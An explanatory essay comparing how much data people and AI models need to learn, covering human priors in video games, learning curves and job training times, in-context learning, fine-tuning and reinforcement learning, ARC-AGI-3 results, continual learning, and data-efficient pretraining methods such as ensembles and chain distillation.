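*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used the redrawn video game mentioned earlier to measure which kinds of prior knowledge matter most. In the original, a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, collects a key and reaches a door. The researchers redrew it in several ways without changing the layout or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

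| What the researchers hid or changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| The keys needed to climb a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
| What each object was | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces a player could stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What each object was, using misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which surfaces were usable, with no two looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
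| Which things were objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues together | 20 | 40 |

With all the visual cues hidden, people took an average of 20 minutes to finish the game, 11 times as long as with the cues visible, and moved around almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. People who quit have no finishing time, so the average probably understates the difficulty.

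The computer player learned by trial and error, with an extra reward for exploring. It couldn't solve this game, so the researchers tested it on a smaller one that people finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. The program needed about 4 million. When the researchers gave the small game new textures, people needed 6,500 inputs and the program still needed about 4 million. Hiding what objects were, which things were objects or which surfaces were usable also made no significant difference to the program. But the program took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its type of neural network, which has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

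These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from visual knowledge. On the ordinary small game, the program needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people. If hiding every cue slowed people down 11-fold there too, they would need about 33,000 inputs, and the program would need 120 to 240 times as many. Visual knowledge would then account for roughly a factor of ten of the gap, leaving a factor of more than a hundred.

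That remainder could come from a better learning rule, but the players had kept many other priors. Characters still fell when unsupported, and the left arrow key still moved the character left. In an otherwise normal game, turning the screen on its side so that gravity pulled sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes. People also knew that games have goals and that moving up or to the right usually counts as progress. The researchers tried combining hidden cues with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and struggled to finish the game despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. They didn't run that version on a large group, so nobody knows how much of the human advantage would have remained.

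In the comments on Knoche's essay, one reader cited a program that learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people, after its designers had given it basic ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals. Byrnes correctly objected that this was no evidence about deep learning, because the program did not use it. But the result does show that good priors can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs, even with a fairly ordinary learning method.

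Priors can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the humans did.

New employees therefore learn quickly where a job resembles the rest of life. Someone starting in a shop already knows what a queue is and why customers get annoyed, but has much less of a head start in learning arbitrary product codes.

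### Why practice brings diminishing returns

People improve quickly when they start a task and slowly after that. Psychologists often describe this with the power law of practice, which *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* writes as

t = A + B × N⁻ᶜ.

Here *t* is the time a task takes on the *N*th attempt, *A* is the fastest time practice can produce, *B* is how much longer than *A* the learner takes at the start, and *C* sets how quickly that extra time shrinks.

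Suppose a new clerk takes 20 minutes to process the first invoice and could never process one in less than 2, so *A* is 2 and *B* is 18, and suppose *C* is 0.5. The tenth invoice takes 2 + 18/√10, or 7.7 minutes, the hundredth takes 3.8 and the thousandth 2.6. The time per invoice falls by over 12 minutes in the first nine repetitions, but by just over one minute in the 900 between the hundredth and the thousandth. Each time the clerk quadruples the total number of invoices processed, the time above the two-minute minimum halves.

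Accuracy can also improve quickly at first and then more slowly. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* found that pupils in Chinese schools practising a musical pitch were right 65.6% of the time on the first attempt, 70.4% on the fifth and 72.7% on the thirtieth. Some of the later gain may not come from learning, because the pupils who kept practising may have been better to begin with.

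A power law describes the improvement of groups better than that of individuals. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* summarizes an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people in 24 experiments. For more than 80% of the people, an exponential curve fitted better than a power law, meaning that each attempt removed a constant share of the remaining room for improvement. Averaging many exponential curves can produce a power law that few individuals follow.

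Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, studied 25,280 records of people who had each played an online brain-training game at least 500 times. A single power law fitted the averages almost perfectly, but individual players often improved in stages. Their performance dropped briefly and then rose above its old level, which Donner and Hardy interpret as a switch to a better strategy. A worker who seems to have stopped improving may therefore need a new method more than more practice.

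### How long it takes to learn a job

The psychologist John Anderson wrote that any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours to learn to a reasonable standard (Anderson, 1982).

At 15 minutes a case, that is about 400 cases. Most jobs require several such skills, so the official learning times for whole occupations are longer.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures preparation time, which is how long a typical worker needs to learn to do a job at an average level. The scale has nine levels, from a short demonstration to more than ten years. *Half of civilian workers required over 1 year of preparation time* (2023) reports that 53.7% of workers in 2022 were in jobs that needed more than a year. *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) reports that only 1.7% had jobs that someone could learn from a demonstration of up to four hours. The Social Security Administration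 classes a job as unskilled if people can learn it within a month (*The physical exertion requirements of unskilled work*).

These figures leave out most general education. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a doctorate as six years of preparation, four for postgraduate study and two for the bachelor's degree, which excludes school and the rest of the bachelor's degree. In that respect preparation time resembles marginal data. But it is a poor measure of practice because it counts calendar time. Apprentices spend part of their time on work they have already mastered, and licensing rules may make people wait after they are competent.

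The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that licence requirements for electricians take from 1,440 days at the 10th percentile to 1,825 at the 90th, or about four to five years. An apprentice who worked on two jobs each working day would help with roughly 2,000 to 2,500 jobs before qualifying.

Average performance is also a lower standard than expert reliability. New drivers, for example, can pass a test after a few dozen hours but still crash more often than experienced ones. Suppose a worker gets 20% of cases wrong at first, and this error rate falls with practice in the same way as the clerk's extra minutes. It would reach 10% by the fourth case, 1% by the 400th and 0.1% by the 40,000th. Few people handle 40,000 cases of anything, which is one reason hospitals and airlines use checklists and second opinions.

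Rare situations add to the number of cases a worker needs. A worker has to handle about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of meeting a situation that comes up once in 100, and about 1,500 for one that comes up once in 500. Manuals and colleagues' stories can teach workers about some of these situations, but it is hard to know how well someone will handle one until it happens.

### What to compare a machine with

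A fair human benchmark depends on what the machine has to learn. People can learn a new concept from a few examples, with some repetition if they have to remember it a month later. They learn a simple tool or routine in minutes or hours, but need hundreds to thousands of cases to do professional work dependably. A machine that needs 1,000 examples to learn one new word is therefore far less efficient than a three-year-old, but one that needs 1,000 invoices to become a reliable bookkeeper may need no more than a person would.

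Each of these figures comes on top of years of general experience, so the matching machine is one that has finished its general training.

Counting cases can make people look more efficient than they are, because each case usually gives an apprentice more than a question and an answer. For example, an electrician explains why a breaker keeps tripping, lets the apprentice try a repair and immediately corrects any mistakes. A fair test would give the machine the same explanations and corrections, and count them as part of its data.

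## How many examples does a trained model need to learn something new?

How much additional data a trained model needs to learn something new depends on how it is taught. It can often use an unfamiliar tool after reading about it once, but it usually needs far more material to learn the tool permanently.

Suppose a payments company has written its own software library, a collection of ready-made code that its programmers reuse. Nobody outside the company has seen the library, so it wasn't in any model's training data. A new programmer would learn it by reading the manual, studying existing code, and making mistakes that colleagues correct. The company can teach a model to use it in three ways.

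| Method | Where the skill is stored | How long it lasts | What the company supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Temporary numbers computed from the input | Until the conversation ends, unless someone saves or reloads the material | The manual, or a few worked examples |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | The weights, or a small addition to them | Until later training overwrites it | Dozens to thousands of examples of correct code |
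| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Until later training overwrites it | Tasks with reliable tests, and computing power for up to thousands of attempts at each |

### What happens inside the model

When a model reads the manual, it computes a set of numbers for every token and uses them each time it produces a new token. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calculates that these numbers take up 320 kilobytes per token in Meta's Llama 3 70B. A 100,000-token manual would take up 32 gigabytes, nearly a quarter as much as the model's weights. The weights have room for only 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens the model trained on, 35 million times less than the model stores for each token of the manual.

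That ratio exaggerates how much more the model learns from its input, since the manual is less than a megabyte of text. Most of the 32 gigabytes is the same text in a form the model can use quickly. But the ratio helps explain why a model can quote an obscure setting from a manual it has just read, yet remember only the gist of most of its training data. It also shows why a model's input can't grow indefinitely.

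Fine-tuning avoids the storage problem. A programmer writes example requests with the correct code for each, and training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to produce that code. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what the model learned earlier, so a model might learn the payments library but get worse at ordinary programming. Many developers therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

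In reinforcement learning, the company supplies tasks and tests, and the model has to find the solutions. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task, as SemiAnalysis explains. Training then scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that did better than average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. For a model that solves a task with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a model that has never seen the library solves a task once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts would include a success less than 1% of the time, and a group of 1,000 would include one 63% of the time. Hard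 tasks therefore need many attempts, or a model already trained on the basics.

Each attempt also yields little information. A pass-or-fail test of the code provides at most one bit, however long the model worked. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than one bit for every 10,000 tokens the model generates. A colleague who says "open a session before you call that function" conveys more information in one sentence.

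But attempts use computing power rather than the company's data, and a thousand copies of a model can each work on their own copy of the same software. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models have improved faster at coding than at using websites. Amazon would soon block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page. Developers can build replicas of websites, but they can't rerun a court case or an election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. In that kind of work, a learner has only the few outcomes it sees to learn from.

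### Learning a language from one book

The closest published parallel to the payments library is a test of translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored the models' translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the spelling matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

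In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a whole Kalamang grammar book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content. One human learner is a weak baseline, but the model had no more Kalamang to work from than the person did.

Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. If the same is true for software, the payments company's manual should include plenty of working code. The finding also suggests that the models of that time made worse use of explanations than a good student does.

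### When one example seems to be enough

Some experiments from 2025 suggest that models can learn from very few examples even when training changes their weights. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as after training on 1,200 problems. But the researchers attributed all but 8.6 points of that gain to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format.

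The usual reply is that such training brings out abilities the model already has. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when each had many attempts. Training had mostly helped the models find solutions they could already produce in fewer attempts.

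Both experiments used training runs that were small by 2026 standards, so their results may not apply to today's largest runs. The distinction still matters to the payments company. One example might be enough to teach a model the company's preferred code layout, because the model has already seen thousands of layouts. But one example can't bring out knowledge of a function the model has never encountered.

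### Unfamiliar games

A test called ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring how fast models learn something really new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

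The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the test. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Players score well by using few actions. An action is anything that changes the game, so a model can think for any length of time without penalty. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games, and that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. The test therefore compares marginal data fairly directly, with actions as the unit.

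Until the summer of 2026, models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggested that they were very poor at learning something new. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best verified score at the March launch at 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The best score had risen to 7.78% by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another kind of setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in the second kind of setup by December.

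Astra needed less experience than people did. In one of its near-perfect runs, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even a successful system to explore much more than a person. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it uses about as many actions as people do.

The two setups differ largely in what they retain. The standard one keeps only the notes Astra writes, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the other. Many of its failures in the standard setup therefore probably came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

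Better record-keeping helped other models as well. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights. The comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the team used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, and had no training on the test games.

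It is less clear how far this fast learning extends. The foundation believes that developers' models had practised heavily on tasks like those in its two earlier tests, whether or not the developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 once used the tests' private colour code correctly, although its instructions mentioned neither the tests nor the code. If something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, Astra's efficiency would depend on a great deal of earlier practice with such games, just as the network Lake and Baroni trained depended on practice with invented languages. The people who tried the games had also played other games before.

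The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Learning what the company's customers will tolerate is not like learning one of these games, but learning the payments library is fairly similar, because a function called twice in the same way usually does the same thing.

### Evidence that models still adapt slowly

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of progress. Progress on three of them sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others. Progress continued at its old pace on the fourth measure, WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools.

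Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. That would support the view that models improve mainly at what developers train them for, but the evidence is weak. Models still improved steadily on WeirdML, and Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend. In the same month, leading models were still scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but their scores had risen sharply by September.

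Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A model can therefore learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need and still not be good enough to replace a colleague.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argued in 2025 that something other than slow learning on the job was holding models back at most useful tasks. In software engineering, Greenblatt thought they mostly failed because they were bad at carrying out long tasks or got confused. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, but an employer who sees one fail still can't tell from the failure alone whether more examples would have helped.

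### Remembering the library next week

Even a model that learns the payments library in an hour may have to learn it again the next day. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, describes this problem in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026). A coding agent may start a session by running 60 commands to list and read a company's files, then do the same in the next session. After one or two tasks, a person would know roughly how the code fits together and stop exploring.

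Asawa led the creation of Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether systems improve with experience. A system works through a series of perhaps 20 to 50 related tasks, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before each task. Then

gain = reward with memory − reward without memory.

Suppose an agent's tenth task in the payments code takes 20 commands if it remembers the first nine tasks, and 60 if it starts fresh. The 40-command difference is its gain from learning. A more capable agent might need only 15 commands either way. It would do the job better, but its gain would be zero because it had learned nothing from the earlier tasks.

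Some of the other tasks involve large databases, or poker against an opponent who follows a fixed strategy, such as calling every bet. A person would soon notice the strategy and exploit it, but a model that starts each hand with no memory of earlier hands never does.

When the benchmark launched in mid-2026, the best systems had a normalized gain of about 25%. The simplest method, leaving the earlier tasks in the model's input, worked best. One specially designed memory system cost eight times as much and produced a third of the gain. Models were also too slow to revise early conclusions. Asawa says some struggled to adjust when a database's structure changed, even after the researchers told them about it. At the payments company, such a model might keep using the old version of a function after an update.

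The 25% measures how much these systems gained from experience, not how they compare with a new employee. It is also a mid-2026 score for memory and may be out of date, because these systems are changing fast. Anthropic showed that its Fable model, which drew general rules from its experience and kept its own notes, did better on the benchmark than its Opus and Sonnet models. The best verified ARC-AGI-3 score rose from about 8% in July to 63% in September with a new model that kept only its own notes, and to nearly 100% when the setup also preserved the model's reasoning.

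### Does each new skill take hundreds of experts?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that even trained models learn inefficiently, because teaching them each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. His evidence includes job advertisements from the companies that sell this material. These companies are looking for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to draft realistic securities filings, and consultants to write up market research.

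These advertisements show how much material developers buy, which could be far more than a model needs. Developers have good reasons to buy extra. Suppose 300 experts each spend 100 hours teaching a model to format documents, for a total of 30,000 hours. If a million customers would otherwise each have spent an hour teaching it the same skill, the training saves 970,000 hours. It would be worthwhile even if the model could have learned the skill from any one of those customers in that hour.

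This also weakens an argument Patel made on the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025. He thought that if models were about to learn on the job, there would be no point in training them to use web browsers and Excel beforehand, so the companies' spending on that training implied that they didn't expect models to learn on the job soon. But his main point, which the macrophage example illustrated, was that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

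For those skills, however, nobody hires hundreds of experts. The payments company would give the model its manual and some code. Even a few corrections can be enough for a model to learn something. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so Patel told it that and rewrote them. After about four paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions. It had learned something about Patel's style, but it lost all of that when the session ended.

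Charlie O'Neill's reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts that pretraining is grotesquely inefficient but objects that the gap measures "the wrong loop". Training is one loop, which a developer goes through at enormous expense. The employer uses the trained model, and its learning within a session is a different loop with a different efficiency.

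Patel's later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, attributes the same position to AI companies and agrees that learning within a session has clearly improved. But Patel doubts that training on tasks with automatic tests will make models fast learners at everything. Amodei told Patel that models trained on short inputs may get worse when used on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, but admits that this is a lot to infer from one remark about input length.

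Greenblatt thinks the difference between people and models is one of degree. People learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could work in a similar way. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each correction. Greenblatt believes both weaknesses are shrinking. There is little public evidence on whether models are learning more from each correction, because companies rarely publish how much their reinforcement learning methods have improved.

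Patel's claim is most convincing for skills that have to work reliably for everyone, without instructions, in fields where tests are hard to write. It is much less convincing for skills that a user can explain in a manual. A model's data disadvantage in learning an additional skill therefore depends more on whether someone can write the skill down than on how new it is.

### Can models keep what they learn?

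Continual learning means building on experience without losing earlier knowledge. The easiest way to attempt it is to have the model save notes for next time. Patel compared this to a saxophone class in which no child would learn to play, because each student makes only one attempt, then the teacher writes down what went wrong and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker.

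The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sure. The notes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the model can write programs to help and try again from exactly the same starting point any number of times. The results on ARC-AGI-3 support Mowshowitz's view, at least for lessons that take the form of rules. Astra invented its own shorthand for objects and plans. When it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then others to deal with guards and predict patrol routes.

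Most knowledge about a payments library consists of rules like these. Notes can also record why programmers made a choice. Patel complained that a coding model undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason into the code as a comment. It is harder to write down why a senior programmer prefers one of two working designs.

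Updating a model's weights would make what it learns permanent without filling up its input, but ordinary training learns too little from a single session. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, does keep learning while in use. It can do this because it predicts the same thing, whether people will accept an edit, for more than 400 million requests a day. Patel had not seen any model learn different kinds of things for different users this way.

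On-policy self-distillation might need fewer examples. Suppose a model has spent a week working on the payments library and still has the whole week in its input. Developers give the same tasks to a copy without that history, and adjust the copy's weights until its predictions match the experienced model's. They can compare the two at every token, so one answer provides thousands of small corrections, while a test would provide a single pass or fail. The copy has to act as if it remembered the useful parts of the week, but it doesn't have to memorize the transcript. It would presumably also learn the experienced model's mistakes.

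Other researchers want to change the model's design. Google's Titans has a small memory module that updates its own weights when something unexpected happens, and Google's Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google's tests measured forgetting and did not show whether the model could pick up new skills in real settings.

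Forecasts of when this will work vary widely. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem may be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, Douglas looks partly right. Models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game and remember them to the end, and Fable can apply lessons from one task to the next. Both abilities rely on notes and context. In June, Snorkel AI's guest Asawa thought that methods that change the weights were at a much earlier stage and that researchers didn't yet fully know how they would fail, but Asawa expects them to work better than notes in the long run.

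Patel was more cautious in a December 2025 forecast, which was that a first version might arrive in 2026 but human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years. Earlier that year, Patel had given even odds that by 2032 a model would learn details and preferences on the job as well as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo agreed with most of Patel's account of what models lacked, but expected AI systems to take over much of AI research first and then find the missing methods quickly.

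Patel pictures a model in late 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the week went well, training would transfer what the model learned into its weights, so every other user would benefit too. The payments company might not want that, since its competitors would be using the same model.

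## Is model training getting more from each word of data?

Text is becoming scarce compared with computing power. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, while the computing developers use for pretraining quadruples. Developers used to collect more text, but now they have a reason to train models that learn more from the text they already have. In small experiments, researchers have cut the text a model needs by a factor of about ten. It is much harder to tell whether the largest models are improving in the same way.

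### What a larger model could save

Researchers usually judge pretraining by its loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability for "chocolate". Its score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so 50% scores 0.69 and 10% scores 2.30. The loss is the average score over all tokens in a test text.

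In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every word. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by limited data.

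Training takes about 6*ND* calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. With the published exponents, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, making the model 1% larger lowers the size penalty by 0.34%. But it leaves room for 1% less data, which raises the data penalty by 0.28%. The budget goes furthest when these two changes cancel out:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.

The size penalty is then b/a times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, where B/D′ᵇ equals that sum. Rearranging gives

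D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.824^3.57 ≈ 8.5.

If a developer already splits the budget optimally, building a larger model could therefore reduce the data needed by at most a factor of 8.5.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published chart and found that the exponents fit the data poorly. Their corrected values, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366, lower the saving to 7.1. The corrected law also agrees better with DeepMind's own advice to use about 20 tokens per weight. With the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, it recommends about 18, while the original law recommends more than 90.

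Leading developers don't split their budgets this way, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained", which would mean about 2,000 tokens per weight. For the same training budget, such a model has a tenth as many weights as the optimal one and ten times as much data. Its size penalty is larger by a factor of 10ᵃ and its data penalty smaller by a factor of 10ᵇ, so the saving from an infinitely large model becomes

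D/D′ = (1 + (b/a) × 10^(a+b))^(1/b) ≈ 204,

or 163 with the corrected exponents.

Much of that saving is possible without an infinite model. By the original formula, a model five times as large as the overtrained one could reach the same loss with a 24th of the data and a fifth of the training computation. But each use of the larger model would cost the developer about five times as much.

Patel puts the ratio between a model's text and a person's at 50,000 to 1,000,000. Dividing that by 204 leaves a gap of roughly 250 to 5,000 times. If the law held that far, Knoche would be right that model size explains a large part of the gap, but people would still need hundreds or thousands of times less text than models.

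DeepMind's law probably doesn't hold for a huge model trained on a small, fixed amount of text. The largest models DeepMind tested had about 16 billion weights and were normally trained on each piece of text once. When Kim and colleagues trained larger and larger models on 200 million tokens by the usual method, one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, although the law predicts that a larger model always does better. The larger model had probably memorized too much of its text.

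A setting called weight decay discourages memorizing by pulling the weights towards zero. The best value for the largest models was 30 times the usual one, and with that value larger models again did better than smaller ones. The size penalty then shrank almost in inverse proportion to the number of weights, with an exponent of 1.02, where DeepMind had found 0.34. The exponents evidently depend on how developers train their models, so 204 is a rough guide to what model size could explain under one training method.

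### Reading the same text again

A developer who can't get more text can train on the same text again, but this eventually stops helping. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens. The models got better at predicting new text for about 9 to 14 passes and then got worse, even though they kept getting better at predicting the text they had trained on.

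An ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, reduces this problem. Suppose two models give the correct next word probabilities of 50% and 10%. Their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.50. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the correct word 30%, for a loss of 1.20. A low probability for the correct word raises the loss sharply, and the other model's higher probability partly makes up for it.

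The benefit has a limit, because models that learn from the same text make some of the same mistakes. In a simplified mathematical model, Yang and colleagues found that the error of *M* models is

S + (T − S)/M,

where *T* is the error of one model and *S* is the part of it that the models share. If *T* is 1.0 and *S* is 0.6, four models bring the error down to 0.7 and eight bring it to 0.65, but no number of models can bring it below 0.6. Still, ensembles can be a good use of computing power. In the team's language experiments, four models together did better than a single model twice as wide that took the same amount of computing to train.

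Researchers score these methods with a data-efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more data a reference method would need to match the result. The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated for unlimited computing power is one such multiplier. Of the systems they trained, the best single model reached 2.09, and the best ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, reached 3.75.

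Larger multipliers came from the NanoGPT Slowrun, an open competition that the research company Q Labs set up in early 2026. Entrants train a model on 100 million tokens of web text and may use as much computing power as they like. Within weeks, the best multiplier rose from 2.4 to about 10.

In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised it further in *q0*. They started from an ensemble of eight separately trained models, which already had a multiplier of about 10. Training each model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so q0 saves many models from the same training run. It trains a model for two passes through the text, saves a copy, and then makes much larger changes to the weights for a while, which pushes the model towards a different solution. After two more passes it saves another copy. Two 128-pass runs produce 128 copies in total.

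Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it, a method the team calls chain distillation. The training text shows only that the next word was "chocolate". The previous copy's predictions also show that "cake" was plausible and "gravel" was not, so the new copy gets more information from the same sentence. Without chain distillation, q0 lost more than half of its advantage over the eight separate models. Last, the team uses a small amount of unseen text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions. The chosen copies are often not the best individually, because a weaker copy can be more useful if it makes different mistakes from the others.

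| Method | Training text | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, best single model | 200 million tokens | 2.09 |
| Kim and colleagues, best ensemble | 200 million tokens | 3.75 |
| Kim and colleagues, unlimited ensemble | 200 million tokens | 5.17 (extrapolated) |
| Mandal and colleagues, eight separate models | 100 million tokens | about 10 |
| q0, 256 passes | 100 million tokens | about 12 |
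| q0, 960 passes | 100 million tokens | about 12.9 |

The two teams used different reference methods, so the table doesn't show that q0 is two and a half times as efficient as the unlimited ensemble. Both teams also rely on repeated passes, strong weight decay and ensembles, so their multipliers overlap and can't be combined into a 65-fold saving.

The multipliers also make small improvements look large. Going from eight separate models to q0 at 256 passes lowered the loss from 3.048 to 3.003, so the typical probability for the correct token rose from about 4.7% to 5.0%. The multiplier rose from 10 to 12 because loss falls so slowly with more data that even a small improvement would otherwise require a lot of extra text.

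On three multiple-choice tests, q0's multiplier was higher, averaging 16. This figure is less certain because the scores have a margin of error of about one percentage point, and a single point can change the multiplier a lot. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, q0's multiplier fell from 17.0 to 14.7 with longer training.

The scores are low. After 960 passes through its dataset, or 96 billion tokens counting repeats, the system correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions. Guessing would get about 25%. Most 13-year-olds would do far better, and the BabyLM organisers estimate that they have encountered about as many words as the dataset contains.

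### Competitions and invented text

BabyLM, the competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears, has produced results that look better. In 2023 the winning models had higher average scores across the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mainly cover grammar and basic language understanding, so the winners had learned a lot about English from little text but hadn't acquired a large model's knowledge. The 2024 winner learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.

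The organisers found that entries generally scored higher when their developers used more computing power. For 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text, since children don't hear everything hundreds of times. In the 2024 track for models that learn from both images and text, no entry beat the organisers' own baseline. This is weak evidence against the idea that models need so much text only because they can't see, though captioned pictures are a poor substitute for what a child experiences.

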